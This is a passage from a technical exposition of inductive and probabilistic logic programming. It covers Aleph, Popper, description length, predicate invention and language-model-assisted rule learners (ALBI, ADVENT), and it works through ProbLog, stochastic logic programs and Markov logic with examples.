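Aleph adds the best clause to H and removes the positive examples that the clause covers. If any remain, Aleph picks one and builds a new bottom clause from it. Here none remain, so the search ends. Aleph never considers a rule about blue cars, because train 0 has no blue car.

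The bottom clause of this example is already the right rule, but bottom clauses are usually much longer. They also include consequences of the rules in B. In Cropper and Dumančić's example, the object `s1` is a red square, and B contains the rules that squares are rectangles and rectangles are polygons. The bottom clause therefore has four conditions: red, square, rectangle and polygon. Aleph could keep any subset of them, which gives 16 possible bodies.

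More facts can also produce ties between rules. If B recorded that car 0 is short and car 1 is long, and the declarations allowed rules to use length, "has a short car" would score as well as "has a red car". Both rules give a valid derivation of `eastbound(train0)`, and two trains are not enough to choose between them.

Working from one example at a time makes Aleph fast, but it also means that Aleph doesn't always find the smallest hypothesis, because the best clause for one example may not be part of the best set of clauses. This approach also makes it hard for Aleph to learn recursive definitions, which define a predicate partly in terms of itself. To learn how to find the last element of a list, for example, Aleph needs examples of both one-element lists and longer ones.

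### The generate, test and constrain loop

Cropper and Morel's system, Popper, takes its name from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that science advances by refuting hypotheses. It proposes a complete hypothesis, tries to refute it, and uses the refutation to exclude others. The loop has three stages:

1. *Generate.* A constraint solver finds a hypothesis that satisfies all the constraints collected so far, starting with the smallest.
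2. *Test.* Prolog checks the hypothesis against every example.
3. *Constrain.* If the hypothesis fails, Popper adds constraints that exclude related hypotheses, and goes back to the first stage.

Popper's language bias just lists the predicates that may occur in heads and in bodies, with optional extras such as types. Popper's rules contain only variables, so B now has the facts `red(car0)` and `blue(car1)` instead of `car_color`. With types that distinguish trains from cars, the search could go as follows.

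The smallest hypothesis is `eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C)`. It covers train 0, as it should, but it also covers train 1, so it is too general. Adding rules would not help, since they could not undo the derivation of `eastbound(train1)`. Popper therefore excludes all generalisations of this hypothesis.

Next, the solver might propose `eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), blue(C)`. This rule covers train 1 and misses train 0, so it is both too general and too specific. Popper again excludes the generalisations, including every hypothesis that contains this rule. It also excludes the specialisations, such as "has a car that is both blue and red", because extra conditions can't make the rule cover train 0.

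The solver then proposes `eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), red(C)`, which passes both tests, and Popper returns it.

Popper recognises generalisations by a comparison of symbols called *subsumption*. One clause subsumes another if replacing its variables can turn all its atoms into atoms of the other clause. Subsumption always implies entailment, so Popper never excludes a correct hypothesis as a generalisation or specialisation of a failed one. Subsumption misses some cases of entailment, but a program can always decide whether it holds, which is not true of entailment between clauses.

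If a hypothesis covers no positive examples, as with the blue-car rule, Popper can also exclude hypotheses that combine it, or a specialisation of it, with other rules. Such a rule contributes nothing, so the smallest correct hypothesis won't include it. This reasoning fails for recursive hypotheses. The rule "the last element of a one-element list is its first element" covers no examples if all the training lists are longer, but a recursive definition needs it to end the recursion.

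In Cropper and Morel's example, Popper has eight candidate definitions of the last element of a list. The first candidate returns the first element, and its failure rules out two others. The next returns the second element, and its failure rules out two more. Popper then tries "reverse the list and take the first element", which works, so it has tested three of the eight candidates. According to *Learning logic programs by explaining their failures* (2021), small programs rule out more when they fail, which is part of the reason for trying them first. Trying them first also guarantees that no correct hypothesis in the space is smaller than Popper's answer. If Popper rules out every candidate, no correct hypothesis exists within the user's limits.

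### Description length as a guard against memorising

A preference for small hypotheses helps to rule out an *enumeration*, which lists the positive examples instead of stating a general rule. Suppose there are twenty trains, and the ten with a red car go east. The red-car rule and a list of ten facts such as `eastbound(train0)` both entail all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. But the list has one atom for each eastbound train, while the rule has three atoms however many there are.

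We can make the comparison more precise by counting the bits in a message that tells someone which trains go east, when they already know everything else about the trains. The message consists of H and any corrections needed to get the labels right. The principle of *minimum description length* is to choose the H that makes the whole message shortest.

A simple code is enough for the trains. Choosing one of four predicates (`eastbound`, `has_car`, `red` and `blue`) takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Choosing one of two variables takes 1 bit, and choosing one of twenty trains takes log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. Ignoring punctuation, the costs are:

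- The red-car rule has three predicates and four arguments, so it takes 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10 bits.
- Each listed fact takes 2 + 4.3 = 6.3 bits, so ten facts take about 63 bits.

This protection depends on having enough examples. A single fact is shorter than the rule, so in the original two-train problem, the shortest hypothesis is `eastbound(train0)`. Popper avoids this hypothesis only because its language bias doesn't allow constants.

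FOIL applies a similar test to each clause. Quinlan and Cameron-Jones require that encoding a clause take no more bits than identifying the examples it covers. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten trains out of twenty, so a clause that covers ten can take up to log₂ 184,756, or about 17.5 bits. A clause that covers one can take up to 4.3 bits, which in the code above is enough for a single condition. FOIL therefore rejects complex clauses that cover very few examples.

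The same accounting applies to noise. Suppose that two of the ten trains labelled eastbound have no red car, so the red-car rule gets two labels out of twenty wrong. If the expected error rate is 10%, the best code uses log₂(1/0.1) = 3.32 bits for each wrong label and log₂(1/0.9) = 0.15 bits for each correct one. The total is 2 × 3.32 + 18 × 0.15, or about 9.4 bits. H could instead include the two trains as exceptions, but that would take two facts of 6.3 bits each, or 12.6 bits. Treating them as errors takes fewer bits, so the learner should keep the simple rule.

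The margin is small, and a different code could reverse the result. There are 190 ways to choose two trains out of twenty, so a code designed for pairs of exceptions would need only 7.6 bits. The decision is clearer if the errors have something in common. With four errors among forty trains, the labels take 18.8 bits, so another ten-bit rule that explained all four would be worth adding.

Muggleton and De Raedt treat this kind of compression as a possible justification for a learned rule. In their Bayesian account, the length of a hypothesis reflects how probable it was before the examples came in. However, Cropper and Dumančić report an objection from Pedro Domingos, who distinguished two versions of Occam's razor. The first is to prefer the simpler of two hypotheses that predict new cases equally well, which few people dispute. The second is that the simpler of two hypotheses that fit the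 training examples equally well will predict new cases better. Most systems rely on the second, but taken literally it is false. A short rule is therefore a reasonable bet, and its success on new trains is separate evidence for it.

Systems also differ in how they handle noise. Aleph accepts clauses that cover some negative examples. The original Popper does not, so one wrong label can make it reject the correct rule along with everything more general or more specific. *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (2022) extends Popper to noisy examples. Most systems still assume that the background knowledge B contains no errors. Differentiable rule learners, which fit rules by gradient descent, tolerate noise better, but *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (Phua, 2026) notes that they usually need retraining for each new set of predicates.

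### Inventing missing predicates

In Muggleton and De Raedt's family example, B lacked a rule for `parent` but already contained the word. Sometimes the word is missing too. Cropper and Dumančić describe a learner that has to define `grandparent` using only `mother` and `father`. It can do this with four rules, one for each combination, which together have 12 atoms. A system capable of *predicate invention* can introduce a new predicate instead:

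```
grandparent(X, Z) :- inv(X, Y), inv(Y, Z).
inv(X, Y) :- father(X, Y).
inv(X, Y) :- mother(X, Y).
```

This version has seven atoms. The invented predicate, `inv`, means "parent", although the learner doesn't give it that name. The shorter definition is easier to find because the number of candidate definitions grows rapidly with their size.

Here the invention only saves space, since replacing `inv` with its definition gives back the four rules. In other cases, the learner can't express the concept at all. Suppose a train goes east if it has two cars of the same colour. A learner with only `has_car` and `car_color` might try this rule:

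```
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), has_car(T, D),
                car_color(C, X), car_color(D, X).
```

The rule covers every train that has a coloured car, because C and D can be the same car. The learner needs a way to express that C and D are different, and neither more conditions of the same kind nor any search strategy can make up for the lack of one. Similarly, a learner that must define sorting may need to invent a recursive predicate for splitting a list.

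Cropper and Dumančić list three difficulties with predicate invention, which they take from Stefan Kramer: when to invent a predicate, how many arguments to give it, and how to judge its quality. Some systems ask the user to declare the arguments and types of each new predicate in advance, so the user must know roughly what is missing. Another system, Metagol, uses metarules and can, for example, remove the first four elements of a list by inventing a predicate that removes two and applying it twice. The invented predicates have names like `inv`, so readers of a derivation have to work out what each one means.

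### Language models that propose and Prolog that checks

Large language models can write logic programs and give predicates sensible names, but they make mistakes. In two systems from 2026, a language model proposes rules or predicates and Prolog checks them.

In *ALBI*, Benterki, Vain and colleagues (2026) replaced Popper's constraint solver with a language model. The model receives B, all the examples and the mode declarations, and proposes three hypotheses at a time. Prolog tests each of them. If none is correct, the model gets back the best one with its score, a few examples that the hypothesis got wrong, and a note on whether it was too general or too specific. If a rule covers some positive examples and no negative ones, ALBI keeps it and asks the model for rules to cover the remaining positive examples.

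Benterki and colleagues used 30 tasks from Popper's benchmark collection, including list programs, game rules and robot strategies. They ran each task twice, once with the original predicate names and once with meaningless names such as `p1`. ALBI solved all 30 with every model and with both sets of names, and Popper also solved all 30.

| System | Average iterations | Average time (seconds) | Average iterations with meaningless names |
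|---|---|---|---|
| Popper | 6.8 | 81.8 | Unaffected by names |
| ALBI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.7 | 333.6 | 2.6 |
| ALBI with GPT 5.4 Pro | 1.4 | 1,631.9 | 1.9 |
| ALBI with Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5 | 397.7 | 2.5 |

ALBI needed fewer iterations than Popper but took about 4 to 20 times as long, because each iteration calls a language model, which is slow. There were exceptions, such as the task `1d_flip`, where Popper took 1,186 seconds and ten refinements while ALBI needed only one or two iterations.

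Renaming the predicates increased the number of iterations by 36% to 67%, so the models used the meanings of the names but could manage without them. Benterki and colleagues take this as evidence of genuine induction. It is good evidence against guessing from names but weaker evidence against memorization, because the benchmark is public and renaming leaves the structure of each task unchanged.

The two systems also searched different spaces. ALBI didn't have Popper's limits on the size of rules, and the models sometimes used parts of Prolog that the language bias had not declared. In the `zendo2` puzzle, ALBI used inequality to find a two-rule solution in four iterations, whereas Popper, which did not have inequality, needed 26. ALBI lacks Popper's guarantees. Its failure to find a solution does not show that none exists, and its attempts to shorten a correct hypothesis can damage it, as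 happened in a program-analysis task with no negative examples.

The other system addresses missing vocabulary. In *ADVENT*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) disguised nine types of poker hand, from one pair to royal flush, as trains. Each hand became a train and each card a car, with the suit as the car's shape and the rank as its load number. When they asked a language model what the data described, it answered that this was Michalski's trains problem and did not mention poker.

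In ADVENT, the language model receives five positive and two negative examples and proposes new predicates with definitions in Prolog. Prolog first checks that the definitions run. It then applies them to a sample of examples and returns the results to the model, with the positive and negative examples listed separately. The model can revise its predicates in up to three rounds, and Aleph then uses them to learn a rule. ADVENT also stores successful predicates and rules for later tasks.

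Without a language model, Aleph learned six of the nine concepts when each card had a fixed position, and none when it did not. For one pair, for instance, the fixed positions let it list all ten pairs of positions as separate rules. Without them, it ran into the same difficulty as with the two cars above, because it could not require two cards to be different. A language model supplied the missing predicate:

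```
has_duplicate_rank(Hand) :- exist_card(Hand, C1), exist_card(Hand, C2),
                            C1 \= C2, rank(C1, R), rank(C2, R).
```

The sign `\=` means "is different from". Aleph then only had to learn that a hand is one pair if it has a duplicate rank.

Yu and colleagues tested seven models: GPT-5-Codex, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Pro, QwQ-32B, GLM-5, MiMo-V2-Omni and DeepSeek-R1. Each had five attempts at every concept, and all the following results are without fixed card positions:

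| Method | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Aleph alone | 0 of 9 concepts |
| Language model without checking | 58% |
| Language model that criticises its own predicates | 73% |
| Language model with Prolog checking (ADVENT) | 80% |
| ADVENT without stored predicates | 67% |

Prolog checking helped six of the seven models, and the weakest gained the most. MiMo-V2-Omni's success rate rose from 31% to 93%, and DeepSeek-R1's from 51% to 87%. Self-criticism was less reliable and reduced QwQ-32B's success rate from 62% to 49%. Stored predicates were most useful for concepts that combine earlier ones. They raised the success rate for straight flushes from 63% to 94% but lowered it for plain flushes from 100% to 91%, perhaps because the extra predicates were a distraction.

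Part of ADVENT's advantage over Aleph is that the language models could use predicates that were not in the background knowledge B. For example, B lacked inequality. An engineer who noticed the problem could have added it by hand, but the models also identified the need for it. For straights, they built a longer chain of definitions, with predicates for the lowest rank, the highest rank and consecutive ranks.

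Readable names have their own risk, because people may trust them without checking the definitions. For example, the learned rule for `one_pair` also covers a full house, which has duplicate ranks too. Yu and colleagues drew each concept's negative examples only from lower-ranked hands, so no full house appeared as a counterexample.

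## Choosing what the probabilities refer to and computing them

Most rules have exceptions, and databases usually contain some false entries, but a theory can include doubtful rules and facts if each has a probability. A statement such as "birds fly with probability 0.9" has two possible meanings, which belong to different logics.

### Frequencies and degrees of belief

A probability could be a frequency in a population, such as a 90% chance that a bird picked at random can fly, which anyone can test by counting birds. It could also be a degree of belief about one bird, as in "Tweety flies with probability 0.9". Tweety either flies or doesn't, so counting can't test this claim. The 0.9 is the total weight that someone gives to the possible worlds in which Tweety flies.

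*An Analysis of First-Order Logics of Probability* (Halpern, 1989) gave both readings a precise meaning, assigning probabilities to objects in the first and to possible worlds in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* illustrates the difference with marbles. If a vase is known to contain five black marbles and four white ones, a randomly chosen marble is black with probability 5/9. If a vase instead holds four black marbles, four white ones and a last marble that is equally likely to be black or white, there are two possible worlds, one for each color of the last marble. The last marble is black with probability 1/2, which differs from the frequency of black marbles in either world (5/9 in one and 4/9 in the other).

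The logic also needs conditional probabilities to express statements such as "90% of birds fly", which means that the number of flying birds divided by the number of birds is 0.9. Assigning a probability of 90% to the rule "if x is a bird, then x flies" would not express this, because the rule is true of anything that is not a bird. In a zoo with 10 penguins and 90 fish, the rule is true of 90% of the animals, although none of the birds can fly.

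Halpern also combined the two readings in one logic, but neither kind of number determines the other. Going from "90% of birds fly" to "Tweety flies with probability 0.9" requires assuming that, as far as anyone knows, Tweety is a typical bird. If the background knowledge includes the fact that Tweety is a penguin, the frequency among all birds is the wrong one to use.

Training examples are statements about particular objects, such as `eastbound(train0)`, so deriving them with some probability usually calls for the second reading.

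### Why practical languages are restricted

Halpern found that first-order logics of probability, unlike ordinary first-order logic, have no complete proof system in general, so some valid statements can't be derived whatever inference rules are used. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites a stronger form of this result by Martín Abadi and Halpern, which is that an inference can be valid even though no procedure will ever confirm it.

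Banning arithmetic doesn't remove this problem. The original proofs relied on adding and multiplying probabilities, but Speranski and Grefenshtein (2026) found in *On the complexity of first-order logics of probability* that the logics are just as hard without these operations. In their small fragments, a basic statement can only equate two probabilities or compare one with a variable that stands for a number. Under the possible-worlds reading, the logic is just as hard even with a single one-place predicate such as `flies`. Banning the number variables too makes the logics easier, but still too hard for any complete proof system.

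Practical languages therefore allow much less. Three kinds have been especially influential, and "derive" means something different in each.

### Independent facts with ordinary rules

The first kind attaches probabilities to facts, treats these facts as independent, and otherwise works like Prolog. Its meaning comes from Sato's *distribution semantics*, which David Poole had anticipated in a more limited form in 1993. ProbLog is the best-known language of this kind. Kimmig, Demoen and colleagues (2010) note in *On the Implementation of the Probabilistic Logic Programming Language ProbLog* that researchers have defined the same semantics several times under different names.

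The probability of a possible world is a product with one factor for each uncertain fact:

P(world) = (product of p for each true fact) × (product of 1 − p for each false fact)

The *success probability* of a statement is the sum of the probabilities of the worlds in which it can be derived. Each derivation within a world is an ordinary logical one that doesn't use probabilities.

In 2007, Kimmig and colleagues illustrated this with a program about six scientific papers, called a to f. It has two rules:

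```
related(X, Y) :- similar(X, Y).
related(X, Y) :- similar(X, Z), related(Z, Y).
```

Two papers are related if they are similar, or if the first is similar to a third paper that is related to the second. The early version of ProbLog that they used allowed probabilities on rules as well as facts. The first rule is certain, and the second has a probability of 0.8. The program also has six facts about similarity, which might come from comparing keywords:

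| Fact | Probability |
|---|---|
| `similar(d, b)` | 0.9 |
| `similar(a, c)` | 0.8 |
| `similar(c, b)` | 0.7 |
| `similar(e, c)` | 0.7 |
| `similar(d, c)` | 0.6 |
| `similar(f, a)` | 0.5 |

Seven of the eight clauses are uncertain, so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible worlds.

The statement `related(d, b)` has two derivations:

- The direct one uses the first rule and `similar(d, b)`. Its probability is 1.0 × 0.9 = 0.9.
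- The indirect one goes through paper c. It uses both rules, `similar(d, c)` and `similar(c, b)`, and its probability is 0.8 × 0.6 × 1.0 × 0.7 = 0.336.

These add up to 1.236, which is too much because the worlds in which both derivations work count twice.

To count each world once, we can split the worlds by whether `similar(d, b)` is true. It is true with probability 0.9, and then the direct derivation works, whether or not the indirect one does. It is false with probability 0.1, and then the indirect derivation has to work, which it does with probability 0.336. The success probability is therefore 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.336 = 0.9336.

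The same worlds show how to learn from an observation. Suppose an expert confirms that d and b are related. This rules out the worlds in which `related(d, b)` has no derivation, and the remaining probabilities have to be divided by 0.9336 so that they add up to 1 again. Every world in which `similar(d, b)` is true survives, so the probability of that fact rises to 0.9 / 0.9336, or about 0.964. The other premises gain much less:

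| Clause | Before | After observing `related(d, b)` |
|---|---|---|
| `similar(d, b)` | 0.9 | 0.964 |
| `similar(d, c)` | 0.6 | 0.614 |
| `similar(c, b)` | 0.7 | 0.711 |
| The second rule | 0.8 | 0.807 |
| `similar(a, c)` | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If the expert then finds that d and b are not similar, only the indirect derivation can explain the observation, so its three uncertain clauses all rise to probability 1.

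All these figures depend on the closed-world assumption, under which a similarity that nobody recorded counts as false rather than unknown. The value 0.9336 is the probability that `related(d, b)` follows from the true part of the program. Only if the program includes every way in which the papers could be related is it also the probability that they are.

### One draw for a rule, or one for each use

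The indirect derivation used the second rule once. A derivation of `related(f, b)` has to use it twice, because the chain runs from f to a, from a to c, and from c to b. The three similarities have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.7, which multiply to 0.28. But it isn't obvious whether the rule's 0.8 should count once or twice.

In the 2007 program, the rule's probability counts once, because a possible world either includes the rule for all papers or omits it. The success probability is therefore 0.8 × 0.28 = 0.224.

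Later versions of ProbLog attach probabilities only to facts, so a programmer expresses doubt about a rule by adding an uncertain fact to its body. One version of the second rule reproduces the 2007 result:

```
0.8 :: works.
related(X, Y) :- similar(X, Z), related(Z, Y), works.
```

Another version has a separate uncertain fact for every three papers:

```
0.8 :: works(X, Z, Y).
related(X, Y) :- similar(X, Z), related(Z, Y), works(X, Z, Y).
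```

Now the derivation of `related(f, b)` depends on two such facts, `works(f, a, b)` and `works(a, c, b)`, and the success probability is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.28, or about 0.179. The gap widens as the chain gets longer. After ten uses of the rule, the factor is still 0.8 in the first version but only about 0.11 in the second.

The first version suits a general law that may be false. The second suits a rule of thumb that works about 80% of the time, which is closer to a frequency. A counterexample also affects them differently. Suppose an expert confirms that d is similar to c and c to b, but finds that d and b are not related. In the first version, this refutes the rule, and the probability of `related(f, b)` drops to 0. In the second, the rule has failed only for d, c and b, and the probability of `related(f, b)` rises to 0.256 because `similar(c, b)` is now certain.

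### Probabilities on the steps of a proof

A *stochastic logic program*, which Muggleton introduced in the 1990s, also has numbers next to its clauses, but they describe how a prover chooses among clauses. In the standard form, the numbers for all clauses with the same head predicate add up to 1. To prove a goal, the prover picks one of the clauses for the goal's predicate at random, using the numbers as probabilities. If the clause does not fit the goal, the attempt fails.

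Cussens (2013), in *Stochastic Logic Programs*, gives an example of a small grammar in which a sentence is a noun, a verb and another noun. Each noun is "joe" with probability 0.4 and "kim" with probability 0.6, and the verb is "sees" with probability 0.3 and "likes" with probability 0.7. The grammar produces "kim likes joe" with probability 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.168. This is how often the grammar produces the sentence, not how likely it is that Kim likes Joe.

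Suppose we only want sentences in which both nouns are the same. The two nouns match with probability 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, so 48% of attempts fail. To get a distribution over the successful derivations, we divide their probabilities by 0.52. "Kim likes kim" then has probability 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.6 / 0.52, or about 0.48.

In this kind of program, the probability of a statement is the sum of the probabilities of its derivations, because each run of the prover follows only one derivation. For example, suppose the prover chooses between the two rules for `related` with probability 1/2 each and among the six similarities with probability 1/6 each. The direct derivation of `related(d, b)` has probability 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/12, and the indirect one has probability 1/2 × 1/6 × 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/144, so the total is 13/144, or about 0.09.

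This is a poor estimate of whether the papers are related, and it isn't meant as one. Adding a seventh pair of similar papers would reduce the share of each of the other six, although they would be just as similar as before. The program does let us compare derivations. Of the successful runs, 12 in 13 use the direct derivation.

In *DeepProofLog*, Jiao, Castellano Ontiveros and colleagues (2025) describe the probabilities as uncertainty about how a prover behaves, rather than about the world. Their system replaces fixed probabilities with a neural network that chooses each proof step based on everything still to be proved. They chose this approach for speed, since it avoids the problem of derivations that hold in the same world. The system computes exact results when there are few enough possible goals, and otherwise learns from a sample of derivations. On standard benchmarks, it outperformed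 earlier systems that combine logic with neural networks.

### Weighted formulas

*Markov logic*, which Matthew Richardson and Pedro Domingos introduced in 2006, gives up derivations altogether. Every formula has a weight, and a possible world may violate some of the formulas. If n_i is the number of instances of formula i that are true in a world, and w_i is the formula's weight, then:

P(world) = exp(w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + …) / Z

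Here exp is the exponential function, and Z is the sum of the same expression over all worlds, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. A world is less probable if it violates more formulas or formulas with higher weights. An infinite weight makes a formula compulsory.

For example, suppose the red-car rule has weight 2 and the facts about the cars are certain. Train 0 has a red car, so the rule is true if train 0 goes east and false if it doesn't. The two cases have relative weights e² and 1, so the probability that train 0 goes east is e² / (e² + 1), or about 0.88. A logistic regression that gives the train a score of 2 gives the same probability.

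Train 1 has only a blue car, so the rule is true whether or not the train goes east. Markov logic gives the two cases equal weight, so train 1 goes east with probability 0.5. In ProbLog the probability would be 0, because `eastbound(train1)` has no derivation. Markov logic doesn't make the closed-world assumption, so a statement without support can be either true or false.

An advantage of weights is that a theory remains usable when its sources contradict each other. Lee and Wang (2016), in *Weighted Rules under the Stable Model Semantics*, take three compulsory rules: resident birds are birds, migratory birds are birds, and nothing is both resident and migratory. One database lists Jo as a resident bird, and another lists Jo as a migratory bird. If these entries have weights 2 and 1, four worlds obey the rules:

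| Jo is | Relative weight | Probability in Markov logic |
|---|---|---|
| A resident bird | e² = 7.39 | 0.61 |
| A migratory bird | e = 2.72 | 0.22 |
| A bird, but neither resident nor migratory | 1 | 0.08 |
| Not a bird | 1 | 0.08 |

So Jo is probably a bird, and more likely a resident one. But in the third world, Jo is a bird even though no rule or database entry implies this. The rules allow this world because they only give sufficient conditions for being a bird.

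Markov logic would likewise allow worlds for the `related` program in which two papers are related but no chain of similarities connects them. *Inference and Learning in Probabilistic Logic Programs using Weighted Boolean Formulas* (Fierens, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2013) lists this inability to express inductive definitions as a difference between Markov logic and languages such as ProbLog. Lee and Wang's language keeps the weights but excludes worlds with unsupported statements, such as the third world in the table. They show that it includes ProbLog as a special case.

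Markov logic itself gives an example a probability but no derivation. A reader can list the formulas that raised or lowered the probability, but the normalizing constant Z depends on every possible world, so no short chain of steps leads from premises to conclusion. For justifying individual examples, Markov logic has much the same limits as logistic regression.

### Compiling derivations into a decision diagram

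The split that gave 0.9336 works for two derivations, but most problems have more. Another method, *inclusion–exclusion*, adds the probabilities of the single derivations, subtracts those of the pairs, adds those of the triples, and so on. Ten derivations require 1,023 terms, and the method is reported to handle about ten derivations at most.

ProbLog instead finds all derivations of a statement and compiles them into a *binary decision diagram*. This is a series of yes-or-no questions about the uncertain clauses, which ends as soon as the answer is settled. For `related(d, b)`, it could be:

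```
Is similar(d, b) true?
    yes: derivable
    no:  Does the second rule hold?
        no:  not derivable
        yes: Is similar(d, c) true?
            no:  not derivable
            yes: Is similar(c, b) true?
                no:  not derivable
                yes: derivable
```

The program computes the probability from the bottom up. At each question, it multiplies the value of each branch by the probability of the answer that leads to it, then adds the results. The last question has the value 0.7, the one above it 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and the next 0.8 × 0.42 = 0.336. The first question has the value 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.336 = 0.9336.

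Diagrams save the most work when different branches lead to the same remaining problem. In a network from the 2010 paper by Kimmig and colleagues, the task is to get from node a to node d:

```
0.8 :: edge(a, c).    0.7 :: edge(a, b).    0.6 :: edge(b, c).
0.9 :: edge(c, d).    0.8 :: edge(c, e).    0.5 :: edge(e, d).
```

All four routes pass through c. They reach it directly or through b, then continue to d directly or through e. The questions about getting from c to d are the same however a route reaches c, so the diagram includes them only once. The probability of getting from c to d is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.94, and the probability that at least one complete route exists is about 0.831. The whole diagram has six questions, while a tree with questions about all six edges in every branch would have 63.

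Kimmig and colleagues report that decision diagrams can handle tens of thousands of derivations. However, a diagram's size depends on the order in which it tests the variables, and for some problems no order keeps it small.

There is a more basic reason why no method works well for every program. Suppose every edge in the network had probability 1/2. All 64 possible worlds would then be equally probable, and the success probability of a statement would be the share of worlds in which it has a derivation. For the statement that d can be reached from c, this share is 40 out of 64, or 0.625. An algorithm that computes success probabilities can therefore count the worlds in which a statement has a derivation.

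Showing that a statement can be true takes only one derivation. Counting the worlds in which it is true is often much harder, because it requires keeping track of how all the statement's derivations overlap. Computing a success probability is *#P-hard*, meaning at least as hard as any problem in *#P*, a class of counting problems. An algorithm that computed success probabilities quickly in all cases would also solve every problem in the better-known class NP quickly. Exact computation in Markov logic is #P-hard too.

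Some languages avoid overlapping derivations by restricting which programs are allowed. PRISM, which Sato developed with Yoshitaka Kameya, requires that no two derivations of a statement hold in the same world, so that it can add their probabilities. The program about related papers breaks this rule.

The second version of ProbLog, by Fierens and colleagues, instead translates the program into a logical formula without variables, with a weight for each uncertain fact, and then uses general-purpose software for weighted counting. The translation has to include the closed-world assumption, so that a statement is true *only if* the body of one of its rules is true. Unlike the first version, the second can compute probabilities, such as the 0.964 above, after an observation about any statement. Computing the probabilities remains #P-hard in the worst case.

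### Bounds from some of the derivations

Even a network with a few dozen edges can have a million paths between two nodes, which is too many to compile. Kimmig and colleagues wanted to use ProbLog on a biological network with about a million nodes and six million edges, so they developed ways to stop the computation early and still limit the error.

Any set of derivations gives a lower bound on the success probability, because further derivations can only add worlds in which the query succeeds. Treating unfinished derivations as if they had succeeded gives an upper bound. ProbLog abandons a derivation when its probability falls below a threshold, and counts it as a success when computing the upper bound.

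With a threshold of 0.5, the direct derivation of `related(d, b)` succeeds with probability 0.9. The probability of the indirect one falls to 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 after the second rule and `similar(d, c)`, so ProbLog stops there. The lower bound is 0.9, and the upper bound is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.48 = 0.948. If this gap is too large, ProbLog lowers the threshold and searches again. At 0.25 it completes the indirect derivation, and both bounds become 0.9336.

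Another way to get an upper bound is to look for cases where the statement fails. If neither `similar(d, b)` nor `similar(d, c)` is true, `related(d, b)` has no derivation. This happens with probability 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, so the success probability can't exceed 0.96.

Renkens, Kimmig and De Raedt (2015), in *Lazy Explanation-Based Approximation for Probabilistic Logic Programming*, used this method but expanded rules only when the search needed them. They tested it on 500 queries about a biological network, with a limit of 15 minutes per query:

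| Gap between the bounds | Expanding all rules first | Reasoning forward from the facts | Expanding rules when needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | 0 | 30 | 89 |
| 0.01 to 0.25 | 0 | 207 | 272 |
| 0.25 to 1 | 0 | 263 | 139 |
| No information | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Even the best method left a gap of at least 0.25 for more than a quarter of the queries.

A program can also sample possible worlds and count how many contain a derivation. With 1,000 samples, the estimate for `related(d, b)` would usually be within 0.015 of the correct value. Sampling is simple and works with very large programs, but unlike the bounds from derivations, its error limits are not certain to hold.

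### Where independence fails

All these calculations multiply probabilities, which is correct only if the uncertain facts are independent, but the conclusions drawn from those facts can depend on each other. In an example from Fierens and colleagues, a burglary has probability 0.1 and an earthquake 0.2, and either sets off an alarm, so the alarm goes off with probability 0.28. Mary and John each hear the alarm with probability 0.7, and call if they do. Each therefore calls with probability 0.28 × 0.7 = 0.196. But if Mary has called, the alarm must have gone off, and the probability that John calls rises to 0.7. A programmer can therefore represent many dependencies by adding a fact that stands for a common cause.

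The program can compute the wrong probability if it omits the common cause. For example, wrong keywords for paper c would affect `similar(a, c)`, `similar(d, c)`, `similar(e, c)` and `similar(c, b)` together, but the program treats these facts as independent. The derivation of `related(f, b)` uses three similarities, whose joint probability is 0.28 if they are independent. If they are not, the same individual probabilities allow any joint probability from 0 to 0.5. Multiplying by the rule's probability of 0.8 gives a success probability anywhere from 0 to 0.4, whereas the program computes 0.224.

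Copied evidence causes a similar error. ProbLog treats two copies of the same fact as two independent facts. If two databases contain `similar(c, b)` from the same source and a programmer includes both entries with probability 0.7 each, the fact's probability rises to 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 without any new evidence.

Facts can also exclude each other. If a photograph taken in fog shows a car that is red with probability 0.9 and blue with probability 0.1, two independent facts would make it both colours with probability 0.09 and neither with probability 0.09. This mistake is easy to find, because it gives positive probability to worlds that are impossible. The solution is to make one choice between the colours:

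```
0.9 :: red(car0).
blue(car0) :- not red(car0).
```

The other two errors don't produce impossible worlds, but comparing the computed probabilities with labelled examples may reveal them. If about 35% of the statements with a computed probability of 0.22 turn out to be true, the mismatch could come from one of these errors, a missing rule, or a bad estimate for a single fact. A more direct test is to compare the rate at which two facts are both wrong to the product of their individual error rates.

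### When one number claims too much

Sometimes the evidence doesn't determine a single probability. *Integrating Belief Domains into Probabilistic Logic Programs* (Azzolini, Riguzzi and Swift, 2025) describes an urn in which 30% of the balls are red, 10% are blue, and the other 60% are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. The probability of drawing a blue ball is between 0.1 and 0.7. ProbLog would need a single number, such as 0.4, which is more precise than the evidence supports.

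Their extension of the distribution semantics computes both limits. It also drops the assumption of independence for evidence from the same source. The evidence guarantees a blue ball with probability 0.1 and a "blue or yellow" ball with probability 0.7. For a rule that requires both, the extension combines the two conditions into "blue" and uses 0.1, because every blue ball is also "blue or yellow". Multiplying the two probabilities as if they were independent would wrongly give 0.07.

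Intervals also arise when the rules leave something open. In *answer set programming*, a theory can have several acceptable sets of conclusions, called answer sets. Azzolini, Mazzotta and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Probabilistic Answer Set Programming*, give this example, in which the semicolon means "or":

```
0.2 :: a.
0.3 :: b.
q :- a.
q ; nq :- b.
```

If `a` is true, `q` follows. If only `b` is true, one answer set contains `q` and another contains `nq`. The two facts give four possible worlds:

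| True facts | Probability | Answer sets with `q` |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.56 | None |
| Only `b` | 0.24 | One of two |
| Only `a` | 0.14 | All |
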